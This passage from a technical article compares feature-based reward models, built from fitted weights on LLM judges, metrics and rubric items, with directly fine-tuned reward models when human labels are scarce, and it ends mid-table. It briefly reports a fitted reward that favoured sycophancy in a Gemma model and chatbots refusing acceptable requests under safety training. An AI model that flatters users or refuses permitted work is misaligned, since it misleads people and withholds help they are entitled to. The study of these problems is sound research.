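People can help choose features too. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two items they preferred and which features decided it. The researchers assumed that the other features didn't matter and swapped their values between the two items to create new labelled pairs. With three features left unmentioned, one answer yields seven extra pairs. The method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons, and a user study found no significant increase in effort. The tasks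 were small, such as choosing mushrooms or flights, and people don't always mention everything that influenced them, but asking staff for a reason would cost the company very little.

Finally, a reward model's score can be used as a feature. The model can respond to qualities that nobody has named, because it learned from people's overall choices. It also learned their mistakes, and its score comes without an explanation.

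### Putting the scores on one scale

Raw scores from different tools can differ greatly in scale. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining reward models, reports that the typical score gap between preferred and rejected responses was 4 to 10 units for a reward model from Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, a model built from several separate ratings. If the two models' raw scores were simply averaged, ArmoRM would almost never change which response scored higher.

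Winata and colleagues rescale each score in three steps. They set a lowest and highest value and move anything outside that range to the nearest end. They then compute

scaled score = (score − lowest)/(highest − lowest)

and subtract the result from 1 if a high score means poor quality. A clarity rating of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.75. Two factual errors, on a count capped at ten, become 0.2 and then 0.8.

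The first step is harder for reward models because their scores have no natural limits. The company would have to choose a range from the scores it has seen, and two excellent summaries that scored above that range would tie. It could instead subtract the feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which would keep their scores different.

The choice of scale matters most for a plain average. A fitted weight can make up for a badly scaled feature, since halving the scores and doubling the weight gives the same result. Decision trees only compare each score to a threshold, so scaling hardly affects them.

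### Combining the features

The simplest combiner is the plain average of the N scaled scores:

s = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N)/N

It needs no labels, though a few help to check that the features belong in it. Other methods also set weights without labels, based on how much the features agree with each other.

With preference labels, the usual choice is logistic regression on score differences. As in Peng and colleagues' work, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and it goes into the same Bradley-Terry formula as a direct reward model's score. If a₁, …, a_N are the features of summary A and b₁, …, b_N those of summary B, then

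P(A preferred to B) = σ(w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + w_N(a_N − b_N))

The loss is also the same, but training adjusts only the N weights. The regression should have no constant term, because swapping A and B ought to turn a probability of 0.7 into 0.3.

Suppose the company uses three features, measured in standard deviations: whether the complaint supports the summary, how clear the summary is, and how long it is. Summary A is 0.8 higher than B on support, 0.4 lower on clarity, and 1.0 higher on length. The fitted weights are 0.9, 0.5 and −0.3. The weighted difference is

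0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) + (−0.3) × 1.0 = 0.72 − 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.22

and σ(0.22) is 0.55, so the reward model slightly favours A. If the weight on length were −0.6, the sum would be −0.08 and the probability 0.48, and the reward model would choose B. Close calls like this depend on the exact weights, and a small sample of labels leaves those uncertain.

If a staff member then picks A, training changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the summaries on that feature and to the 0.45 probability that the model gave B. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become about 0.94, 0.48 and −0.26, and the probability for A rises to 0.57. The weight on clarity falls slightly because the staff member chose the less clear summary.

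**Bayesian optimisation.** Logistic regression fits probabilities, but a team may care more about a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau. Ordinary training can't work on tau directly, because a small change in a weight has no effect on it until some pair changes order. Winata and colleagues instead search for the weights

w* = the w that maximises ρ(w₁y₁ + … + w_N y_N, z)

where z stands for the human ratings and ρ for the measure of agreement. The program tries five sets of weights and measures the agreement each one gives. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the agreement for untried weights and how uncertain each prediction is. It next tries weights that look either promising or poorly explored, and repeats this 40 to 100 times. Many of the final weights tend to be zero. When two features are nearly identical, as two versions of ROUGE were, the search often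 drops one.

Winata and colleagues also tried multiplying features in pairs before weighting them. This made almost no difference for translation and lowered accuracy on chatbot responses from 93.5% to 91.2%.

**Boosted trees.** A weighted sum gives each feature the same influence everywhere. The company's staff might care about clarity only once a summary is accurate. A decision tree can represent that rule: if support is below 0.5, subtract 0.6, and otherwise, if clarity is above 0.7, add 0.2. Boosting adds up many small trees,

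s = η(T₁(y) + T₂(y) + … + T_M(y))

where y is the list of features, each tree T is fitted to the errors left by the trees before it, and η is a small number that limits how much any one tree can change the score. Winata and colleagues used a program called XGBoost with between 100 and 1,000 trees. So many adjustable thresholds can also fit accidents in a small set of labels.

**Partial least squares.** Ryan and colleagues' AutoMetrics uses this method, which suits a situation with few labels and many overlapping features. Suppose the company includes two clarity judges that nearly always agree. Ordinary regression can't tell which of them deserves the credit, and may give one a weight of 3.0 and the other −2.6. Partial least squares starts by weighting each feature by its own relation to the human ratings:

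w_i = c_i/√(c₁² + … + c_N²), t = w₁y₁ + … + w_N y_N, predicted rating = average rating + b × t

Here c_i is the covariance between feature i and the ratings, each y is measured from its mean, and an ordinary regression on t gives b. If the features are standardised and their correlations with the ratings are 0.4 for support and 0.3 for each clarity judge, the weights are 0.69, 0.51 and 0.51. If one combination isn't enough, the method removes what t accounts for from the features and repeats the steps on the remainder. A team with preference labels can use score differences as the features and code the choices as 1 and −1.

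The weights stay stable because the first step treats each feature separately, but this also means that duplicate features count more than once. Here the two clarity judges together get more weight than support, even though support is the best single feature.

### Dropping features

A reward model with fewer features takes less compute to run and is less likely to fit chance patterns in the labels. Winata and colleagues train the boosted trees on all the features, remove the one that contributed least, and train again. After several rounds, they keep the set that did best in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the labels and tests on the rest. They also tested a simpler method, which keeps only the few features that correlate best with the labels. On news summaries, boosted trees with just two LLM-based metrics, G-Eval and UniEval, reached a tau of 0.447, compared with 0.424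 with every feature. On chatbot responses, however, cutting the weighted sum to three reward models lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 92.8%.

Gaebler and colleagues cut their 329 items to 89 before fitting any weights, mainly by removing those that hardly varied across their responses. An item that never varies can't affect a choice in that data, but it may matter later, when the system receives a different kind of request.

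### What MetaMetrics gained on five tasks

Winata and colleagues tested their method, MetaMetrics, on five tasks. The table compares the best single scorer they list with a plain average and the two fitted combiners. Translation figures are an average of several correlations, chatbot response figures are pairwise accuracy in percent, and the rest are Kendall's tau.

| Task | Items used for fitting | Best single scorer | Plain average | Weighted sum | Boosted trees |
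|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 510 | 0.422 | 0.151 | 0.433 | 0.424 |
| Translation, with references | 150,343 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.819 | 0.825 |
| Question answering, pooled | 7,675 | 0.494 | 0.449 | 0.512 | 0.536 |
| Image captions, Flickr8k | 1,746 | 0.603 | not given | 0.664 | 0.670 |
| Image captions, THumB | 600 | 0.292 | not given | 0.329 | 0.277 |
| Chatbot responses, RewardBench | 125,148 | 94.1 | 92.5 | 93.5 | 92.9 |

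Fitting helped most where the features varied widely in quality. On the news summaries, a plain average did far worse than G-Eval alone. The reported running times suggest that the average weighted G-Eval equally with more than a dozen weak metrics. Fitting the weights mostly solved this by relying on G-Eval. For fluency ratings, the search gave G-Eval all the weight, so the combination scored the same as G-Eval. In translation, where the best metrics were already strong, fitting weights to 150,000 ratings did not improve on a plain average.

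The smallest datasets come closest to the company's situation. On a question-answering set with 90 items for fitting, ROUGE alone had a tau of 0.52, compared with 0.46 for the weighted sum and 0.49 for boosted trees. On another set with 150 items for fitting, the weighted sum only matched ROUGE at 0.59, while boosted trees reached 0.63 after pruning. The test sets had 210 and 350 items, so differences of a few hundredths could be chance. Even so, fitting weights to 100 labels may not beat the company's best single feature.

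Fitted weights carried over fairly well to related data. With two caption datasets, a weighted sum fitted on either one beat every individual metric on the other, by 0.035 in one direction and 0.006 in the reverse.

On RewardBench, every feature was itself a reward model. The weighted sum scored 93.5%, compared with 92.5% for a plain average and 94.1% for the best single model in the table, a 70-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. Winata and colleagues excluded models above 10.7 billion parameters as features so that the rest would run on a single graphics card. The six models that received weight have about 35 billion parameters in total. The best of them scored 92.9%, which is 0.6 points below the weighted sum and 0.4 above the plain average. The 0.6-point gain is useful if the models are already running, but small given the work of running six models instead of one.

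This result does not show that combining features reduces the number of human labels needed. Winata and colleagues fitted the weights to 81,973 pairs from one collection and 43,175 from another. Together, these are about three times the size of HelpSteer3, which is itself large enough to train a direct reward model, and the features had their own training labels. Some of the pairs come from synthetic datasets rather than human judgements. Skywork also published the larger collection as training data for its own reward models, one of which is among the six features. That model will look more accurate on pairs it has already seen, so the fitting may have given it too much weight.

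### Ten judges and simulated raters

Sprejer and colleagues tested combiners on features that had not been trained for the purpose. These features were ten judges' ratings of 2,000 responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. For the combiners to predict, the researchers had an LLM rate the same responses from 0 to 10 while playing one of 14 characters, such as a child, a professor or a chief executive. They fitted the combiners on 80% of the items and tested them on the rest.

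They measured success by R², the share of the variation in ratings that a scorer accounts for, where 1 is perfect. The best single judge reached 0.353. The average of all ten, stretched to the 0–10 scale, reached 0.498. A small neural network reached 0.578, and a generalised additive model reached 0.575. The additive model has the form

s = f₁(y₁) + f₂(y₂) + … + f₁₀(y₁₀)

where each f is a smooth curve fitted to the data, so a judge's influence can level off at high scores. It did almost as well as the network, and a developer can plot each curve to see what it does.

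The largest gain in R², from 0.353 to 0.498, came from using ten judges instead of one and required no fitting. A linear regression reached 0.544. Sprejer and colleagues describe this baseline as a straight line fitted to the average score. If that is right, more than half of the remaining gain came from rescaling a single number, which doesn't change which of two responses scores higher. The company only needs to pick the best of eight summaries, so it might benefit much less than the R² figures suggest.

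The choice of rater mattered more than the choice of combiner. Fitting the additive model to the average rating of all 14 characters raised R² to 0.695. Fitting it to one character at a time gave values from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for a student. A combiner can't predict which of the 14 characters rated a response, so it could not have accounted for a good part of the unexplained variation.

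Fitting gave some protection against badly calibrated judges. When the researchers made judges too harsh or too generous without changing their rankings, R² for the plain average fell by up to 40%, while the fitted combiners stayed fairly stable. Faulty ratings were a bigger problem, and R² fell below 0.40 when the researchers made half of the characters avoid extreme scores. All the ratings came from an LLM, as did the judges' scores, so the two may agree for reasons that have nothing to do with people. The experiment therefore provides evidence about combiners, but little evidence about how well ten judges would predict what a company's staff prefer.

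### Weights that depend on the prompt

All the combiners so far use the same rule for every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that a fixed rule is too rigid for a general assistant. Safety should count heavily for a question about explosives and hardly at all for one about algebra. Their reward model, ArmoRM, uses a second network to set the weights based on the prompt.

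They began with a direct reward model of 8 billion parameters and froze it. On top they fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 separate ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, using data from eight datasets. These ratings are the features. Most of them rose with the length of the response, so the researchers corrected each one:

r′_i = r_i − λ_i × r_verbosity

They chose each λ so that the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The second network, called a gate, turns the prompt x into 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

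R = g₁(x)r′₁ + … + g₁₉(x)r′₁₉

Suppose one response scores 0.10 higher than another on helpfulness and 0.20 lower on safety. For the algebra question, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, so the more helpful response would score 0.04 higher overall. For the question about explosives, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7, so it would score 0.11 lower.

The researchers trained the gate on preference pairs from ten datasets with the Bradley-Terry loss, after multiplying the scores by a number that started at 100. They needed the multiplier because ArmoRM's scores are close together. Without it, a gap of 0.05 between two responses would give only a 51% probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred. Multiplying by 100 widens the gap to 5 and raises the probability to 99%.

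ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the direct reward model it started from, 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Most of the gain over the direct model came from reasoning, which rose from 86.4 to 97.3, and difficult chat questions, which rose from 65.1 to 76.8. Its score on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. Wang, Xiong and colleagues don't compare the gate with fixed weights, so the additional training data could explain as much of the gain as the way ArmoRM combines its ratings. A hundred labels could not train the gate, which is a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units.

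### Adding written rules to a direct reward model

Mu and colleagues combined the two routes more directly. They had a direct reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness, and wanted their chatbot to refuse certain requests politely without refusing acceptable ones. They kept the reward model's score and added a weighted sum of graded rules:

total reward = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is a feature such as the probability that the response apologises, that it judges the user, or that it complies with the request. The researchers used 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the right response was to comply, refuse briefly, or refuse with sympathy.

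They fitted the weights without collecting human preferences. For each of about 6,700 prompts, they had an LLM write four responses of specified kinds. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two refusals with a fault such as a judgemental tone, and one response that complied. The written policy already ranks these kinds, so the order came free. The researchers then minimised

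loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

If the better response scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.4, the loss is 0.4. Once the gap reaches 1, the pair stops affecting the weights. Fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of response were enough.

The researchers used 518 human-labeled responses to improve the questions put to the judge, not to set the weights. They compared the resulting chatbot with one trained on human ratings of responses to the same safety prompts. Human evaluators checked both, along with a third chatbot trained only for helpfulness.

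| Training reward | Responses free of unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness plus human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness plus graded rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues summarise the two columns with their harmonic mean, which is 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human ratings. This score gives equal weight to the two kinds of error, but a developer who mainly fears unsafe responses might prefer the human ratings. On 790 unsafe prompts from public chat logs, the version trained on human ratings responded safely 99.8% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the version with rules.

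Mu and colleagues also cut the human safety data to 518 responses, the number they had labelled for the rules. The resulting chatbot did slightly worse than the other two on safety and on unnecessary refusals. Different people had produced the two sets of labels, and the researchers call the comparison a rough estimate.

The method needs fewer labels because people have already written down what they want. The company could also write down any requirement that it can state as a rule, and keep its 100 labels for questions of taste.

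### Checking the combination

The company should compare the finished reward model with its best single feature and with a plain average of the features, on labels that were not used to choose features or fit weights. All the judgements about one complaint should be kept together, in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the test includes summaries of complaints that the model has already seen.

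A team should also check the fitted weights for errors. Gaebler and colleagues fitted theirs to rankings made by the same LLM they planned to train, after giving it the constitution as guidance. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Google's Gemma model. The researchers could see this error, which would have been hard to find in a direct reward model, and they changed the weight to a penalty. The model they trained became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions. A team can also prevent such errors by requiring the weights on good qualities to be zero or more and those on bad qualities to be zero or less.

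Small weights are harder to interpret. Sprejer and colleagues found that harmlessness was among the least important judges in their additive model. They measured importance by statistical significance, which depends on both how much a feature matters and how often it varies. If few of the 2,000 responses were harmful, the harmlessness judge's effect would have been hard to detect. A developer who removed the judge because it seemed unimportant could end up with a reward model that doesn't penalize harmful responses.

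A reward model built from metric features can't learn a quality that none of the features measures. In an experiment by Gaebler and colleagues, this limit helped keep gender bias out of the model. They altered more and more preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Direct reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the systems trained with them. The model that combined rubric items hardly changed, because its discrimination item scored only whether men and women were treated differently, not which of them benefited.

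The same limit applies to preferences the company wants to capture. If its staff like summaries that open with the customer's request, but none of the features depends on the order of the content, more labels won't teach the combiner to score those summaries higher. The company would have to notice the pattern in its labels and add a judge that checks how each summary begins.

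## Why fitting weights takes fewer labels, and why it stops improving sooner

With unlimited labels, the company could find the best possible weights for its features, but its reward model would still make mistakes. The error that would remain is the model's floor. With only 100 labels, the weights will also be somewhat wrong, which adds estimation error. For a reward model fitted to n labels,

expected loss = loss of a perfect predictor + floor + estimation error

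and only the estimation error shrinks as n grows.

The loss is the same one that training reduces, measured in nats. Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because people are inconsistent. Guessing has a loss of 0.69 nats per pair. A scorer that gives one response a 70% probability in every pair, and is right 70% of the time, has a loss of 0.61. The difference is only 0.08 nats, so a few hundredths of a nat matter.

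A feature-based reward model has few weights to estimate, but its error usually levels off at a higher value, after which more labels don't help. A direct reward model can usually reach a lower error because it can represent far more patterns of preference, but it needs many more labels to get close to that limit.

### What sets the floor

A missing feature raises the error that remains however many labels are collected. This happens, for example, when the staff care about the order of the content and no feature depends on it. Some preferences may not break down into features at all. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size.

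A feature can also measure the right quality badly. *JudgeProfile* reports that when two LLM judges disagreed about which of two responses was better overall, they still agreed on which was more harmful 91.5% of the time. In those cases, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time (chance would be 50%). If a judge often gets accuracy wrong, changing the weight on its accuracy ratings won't correct them.

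If the combiner's form is too simple, it adds error that more labels can't remove. For example, a weighted sum can't represent the preferences of staff who care about clarity only once a summary is accurate. *JudgeProfile* suggests that this limit may explain why fine-tuning overtook fitted weights on three of four judges when both methods used all the training labels.

Leaving out features doesn't always lower the best achievable accuracy by much. On the same four judges, keeping only the six most influential of the 87 attributes and refitting the weights lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points. But the researchers chose the six separately for each judge and dataset, using all the training labels (about 2,000 per dataset on average), so a team with 80 labels couldn't count on finding the same six.

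### What each weight costs

For a logistic regression with d weights and n labels, the estimation error averages about

d/(2n)

nats, so each weight costs 1/(2n). The typical error in a weight is proportional to 1/√n. The loss is nearly flat around the best weights, so the cost of a small error grows with its square, which is proportional to 1/n. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, give the classical result in full. As n grows, 2n times the excess loss approaches a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has an average of d.

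With 6 weights and 80 labels, estimation error adds an average of 6/160, or about 0.04 nats, to the log loss. That is nearly half the difference between guessing and the 70% scorer. Because samples vary, about one fit in twenty would add more than 0.08 nats. With 320 labels, the average added loss falls below 0.01 nats. Part of the added loss comes from misjudging how confident to be, which doesn't change which of eight summaries scores highest.

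The rule assumes that people's choices follow the logistic formula with these features, that the labels are independent, that the fit doesn't penalise large weights, and that n is large compared with d. A reward model with a floor above zero violates the first assumption. Its estimation error still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the multiplier depends on the data and may not be d/2. Pairs taken from the same few ratings aren't independent.

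Chardon and colleagues also prove that the error is of order d/n in finite samples if the features are normally distributed and n exceeds a constant times d times the signal strength. The signal is strong when choices depend sharply on the features. They don't give a usable value for the constant, so we can't use the theorem to confirm that 80 labels are enough for six weights.

A related result applies directly to preference labels. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. If the labelled pairs vary in every feature, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

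typical error in the score gap ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n))

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score difference over the labelled pairs. Squaring both sides gives the same dependence on d/n as the rule for the loss. C is an unspecified constant, and γ shrinks as the range of possible scores widens. When two responses have very different scores, people almost always choose the better one, so their choices reveal little about the exact size of the gap. Doubling the largest possible score from 2 to 4 multiplies the number of labels the bound requires by about 35. The bound is useful for seeing how the error scales, but not for setting a labelling budget.

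The bound requires fixed features, so it covers a combination of metrics or a linear head on a frozen network, but not ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the network's internal features.

The bound also covers only pairs like the labelled ones. Suppose the two summaries in each of the company's labelled pairs were almost the same length. The labels would give little information about the weight on length, and an error in that weight would hardly affect the bound. But the error could decide the result when the company compares eight summaries of very different lengths. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which picking the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many labels there are. They suggest collecting labels on pairs whose feature differences the existing labels cover poorly. For its next batch, the company could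 choose pairs that differ in length.

### More weights than the labels can support

The d/(2n) rule, which would give a penalty of 0.54 nats, no longer applies when fitting a weight to each of *JudgeProfile*'s 87 attributes with 80 labels. With more weights than labels, some set of weights will match every label, even if the staff had chosen at random. Scaling those weights up always makes the recorded choices more probable under the model, so the weights grow without limit and the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1.

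This problem starts well before there are more weights than labels. By Thomas Cover's 1965 counting argument, 30 weights can match all 80 coin-toss labels about 1% of the time, 40 weights half the time, and 50 weights about 99% of the time. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) extends this to labels that depend on the features. For very large samples of coin tosses, the limit is one weight for every two labels. The limit drops as the labels depend more strongly on the features, because even the true weights then match nearly every label. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) finds that the transition is also sharp at finite sample sizes.

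Chardon and colleagues point out that a strong signal also makes the relative sizes of the weights easier to estimate, even though their overall scale may be far off. The company needs only the relative sizes to pick the best of eight summaries.

A more serious problem is that some useless features will look useful by chance. Suppose the 87 features are unrelated to the staff's choices and to each other. With 80 labels, each feature's correlation with the choices will typically be about 0.11 above or below zero, and the largest of the 87 will be around 0.30 in size. A useful clarity judge might have a correlation no higher than that. With 1,000 labels, the largest chance correlation would be about 0.08.

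Ryan and colleagues suspect that chance correlations affected their two smallest datasets. On 37 labelled travel plans, combining LLM judges written for the task gave a Kendall's tau of 0.43, and adding existing metrics as candidates lowered it to 0.33. On 57 labelled product descriptions, the same addition lowered tau from 0.50 to 0.47. The existing metrics were no better suited to code completion, but that dataset had 5,204 items, and adding the metrics raised tau from 0.13 to 0.15.

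Boosted trees fitted to the MetaMetrics features on the two small datasets had a tau of −0.12 on held-out travel plans and −0.21 on held-out product descriptions. The test sets had at most 35 and 43 items respectively, too few to show that the trees were worse than chance, but there is no sign that the trees learned anything useful.

Running the same few tasks repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, Ryan and colleagues ran an airline assistant eight times on each of 25 tasks, producing 200 scored transcripts. Two of the five metrics their tool selected received negative weights, although an LLM had written both to give better transcripts higher scores. The tool automatically discards such metrics.

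**Selecting features.** A team can choose features before looking at the labels, which uses up none of the information in them. It can also let the fit choose, by adding a penalty proportional to |w₁| + … + |w_N| to the loss. This drives many weights to exactly zero. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, show how much this can help when only k of the d features matter. The best achievable error falls from the order of d/n to the order of

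(k/n) × log(d/k)

and the penalised fit comes close to it under mild conditions on the features. With 6 useful features out of 87, k × log(d/k) is about 16, so the number of labels needed falls by a factor of about five, leaving constants aside. If the company already knew which six mattered, the 16 would become 6. Asking staff for their reasons, as Peng and colleagues did, could supply some of that knowledge.

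**Shrinking weights.** A penalty proportional to w₁² + … + w_N² pulls every weight towards zero without usually removing any. Its effect is to make each weight count as only part of a parameter. If the features are uncorrelated, a weight counts as roughly

s/(s + λ)

where s measures how much the labels reveal about that weight and λ is the strength of the penalty. If s is three times λ, the weight counts as 0.75 of a parameter. If s is a ninth of λ, it counts as 0.1. Adding these up gives the effective number of parameters, which can be far below 87. The penalty also raises the error if the true weights are large, so teams usually choose λ by cross-validation.

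**Correlated features.** Two clarity judges that nearly always agree don't increase the d/(2n) term. An unpenalised regression would make exactly the same predictions if the company replaced their two scores with the average and the difference. But the individual weights become unreliable. At a correlation of 0.95, the uncertainty in each weight is about 3.2 times as large as with no correlation. Ordinary regression might produce weights of 3.0 and −2.6, which give almost the same predictions as 0.2 and 0.2 while the judges agree. If the company later changes its summariser and the judges begin to disagree, the large weights will produce wild scores. Shrinkage helps because it favours the smaller weights.

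### An invented crossover

An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of error combine. Suppose the company's feature-based reward model has 6 weights and a floor of 0.06 nats, while its direct reward model behaves as if it had 400 parameters and has a floor of 0.02 nats. Adding d/(2n) to each model's floor gives the following errors, in nats above a perfect predictor.

| Labels for fitting | Feature-based reward model | Direct reward model |
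|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.098 | outside the formula |
| 500 | 0.066 | outside the formula |
| 2,000 | 0.062 | 0.120 |
| 4,925 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 20,000 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| 100,000 | 0.060 | 0.022 |

The feature-based model gets most of its improvement from the first few hundred labels. Going from 500 labels to 100,000 lowers its error by only 0.006. The direct model has a larger error until about 4,900 labels and a smaller one after that. The number of labels at which they meet is

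n = (difference in parameters)/(2 × difference in floors) = 394/(2 × 0.04) = 4,925

With better features, the direct model needs more labels to catch up with the feature-based model. If a new judge lowered the feature-based model's floor to 0.04 and added one weight, the direct model would catch up at about 9,800 labels. If better features lowered that floor to 0.02, the direct model would never overtake the feature-based one.

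With a better pretrained network, the direct model catches up using fewer labels, because the network already represents most of what it would otherwise have to learn from them. With 100 effective parameters instead of 400, the direct model would catch up at about 1,200 labels. In practice, it may catch up even sooner. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a light form of fine-tuning beat a small model fitted to a judge's frozen internal features on one benchmark when each method used 256 human labels, though neither helped on another benchmark.

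Random label errors favour the feature-based model. By the rule of thumb for wrong labels, a 16% error rate roughly doubles the number of labels needed to reach a given estimation error. It doesn't change either model's error floor, so the number of labels at which the two models perform equally well rises to about 10,700, or about 31,000 at a 30% error rate. This doesn't apply to errors that staff share, which both models may learn.

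Sun and colleagues' results with a small network on frozen embeddings fit this pattern. The network's accuracy also varied much less between training runs than that of the fine-tuned language models.

The same reasoning applies to choosing how to combine the metrics. A plain average needs at most one fitted weight, to turn its scores into probabilities. If the average had a floor of 0.08 and six fitted weights had a floor of 0.06, the fitted weights would start to do better at 125 labels. With fewer, the company should probably use the average. Having too few labels may also be why ROUGE alone beat the fitted combinations on Winata and colleagues' question-answering set, which had 90 items for fitting.

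The 400 effective parameters are only a rough stand-in for a fine-tuned network. Using the actual number of weights instead would give absurd results. Sun and colleagues' small network has almost 600,000 weights, so with 500 labels the d/(2n) rule would give an error of about 600 nats. After pretraining, only some changes to the network are useful for a new task, and training usually stops before the network fits every detail of the labels. Both effects reduce the number of parameters that matter, much as shrinkage does.

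The number of effective parameters isn't fixed either, and can rise as more labels and longer training let the network learn finer distinctions. If it stayed at 400, each doubling of the labels would bring half the improvement of the doubling before. Stiennon and colleagues instead found a fairly steady gain of about 1.1 percentage points per doubling. The example explains why the curves can cross, but the company would have to measure both models on its own data to find out where they do.

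### Labels for checking

The company also needs labels to find out how accurate its reward model is. The number depends on the precision it wants, whichever way it built the model. If a reward model gets a share p of m independent test pairs right, the 95% interval is about

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/m)

At 70% accuracy, 80 test pairs leave a margin of about 10 points either way. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is about 3 points.

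Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is more efficient, because only the pairs on which they disagree matter. If they disagree on 20% of 80 test pairs, one model has to be right on at least 13 of the 16 disagreements for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That is a 12.5 percentage point difference in accuracy. With 1,000 test pairs and 200 disagreements, one model has to be right on about 115, a difference of 3 percentage points.

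With 100 labels, cross-validation lets the company use each one for both fitting and checking, in different rounds. The margin of error on the accuracy would be about 9 points, compared with 20 points if the company set aside only 20 pairs for checking. The company has to repeat the feature selection in every round, using only that round's training labels. If it chose the best 6 of 87 features using all 100 labels and then cross-validated only the weights, features that matched the labels by chance would make the accuracy look too high.

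Both models also need labels for checking their accuracy, so the feature-based model's proportional saving is smaller overall than for fitting alone. In the invented example, the company might fit the feature-based model with 80 labels and the direct model with 5,000, a ratio of about 60 to 1. Measuring either model's accuracy to within 3 points takes another 1,000 labels, which brings the totals to 1,080 and 6,000, a ratio of less than 6 to 1.

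## Comparisons of the two routes at equal numbers of labels

The crossover at about 4,900 labels came from invented numbers. Researchers at Meta and three universities measured a real one in *JudgeProfile*, released in September 2026. They compared fitted weights with fine-tuning on the same labelled pairs, using first 256 per dataset and then all they had, typically about 2,000. Fitted weights did better on all four LLM judges tested when limited to 256 pairs per dataset, but fine-tuning did better on three of the four when both methods used all the pairs.

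The researchers collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources, including chat, summaries and instruction following. They asked 21 LLM judges, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, which response in each pair was better overall. They then asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour, hedging and factual accuracy. They asked about each attribute in a separate call, and asked twice, swapping the order of the responses. The feature for each attribute was +1 if the judge picked response A both times, −1 if it picked B both times, and 0 if it changed its answer or gave no clear one.

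For each source, they then fitted a logistic regression to the labels, with one weight for each attribute and a constant. They call this reweighting because it keeps the judge's answers and changes only how much each one affects the result.

If judges mostly identify the same qualities in a response but weigh them differently, a few labels may be enough to correct the weights. On pairs where two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute questions. This figure excludes the two smallest judges, which picked the response shown second about 80% of the time. Seven people who read 21 disputed pairs showed the same pattern, agreeing on 92.8% of attribute questions but only 57.6% of overall choices.

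The 85.9% makes the features look more reliable than they are, because it covers only the questions that both judges answered consistently in both orders, about 22% of the total. When the researchers counted "no clear answer" as an answer and corrected for chance, the judges agreed slightly less on attributes than on the winner. Between 36% and 73% of the features were 0, depending on the judge.

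### Where reweighting helped

Reweighting with all the training labels raised the average accuracy of the 21 judges from 66.5% to 72.0%. More than a quarter of this gain came from one source, RM-Bench. The researchers used only the RM-Bench pairs in which a plain response was preferred to a more elaborate one, so penalizing length and formatting was enough to get nearly all of them right. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 4.0 points.

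The gain also depended on what the labels measured. It was 16.5 points on human judgements from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and 6.3 points on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. On JudgeBench, which mostly tests whether an answer is right, average accuracy fell by 2.4 points, and the accuracy of Kimi K3, the largest judge, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. The regression used only the attribute answers and left out the judge's own overall verdict, which in this case was much more accurate than anything the weights could reconstruct. A team could avoid some of this loss by adding the overall verdict as another feature.

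Kimi K3's result on summaries matters more for the company. Before reweighting, its judgments matched the human labels on 72.9% of pairs, about as often as Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another. Fitting weights to 3,000 labels raised this to 73.5%. A company that can afford a judge this strong may gain little from fitting weights, unless its staff want something unusual from a summary.

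### Reweighting against fine-tuning

The researchers compared reweighting with LoRA for four judges. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original network and trains a small set of added weights. The table gives accuracy in percent on the same 11,765 test pairs. "All" means 463 to 3,361 training labels per source, with a median of 2,131.

| Method and labels per source | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
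|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge, none | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Reweighting, 32 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
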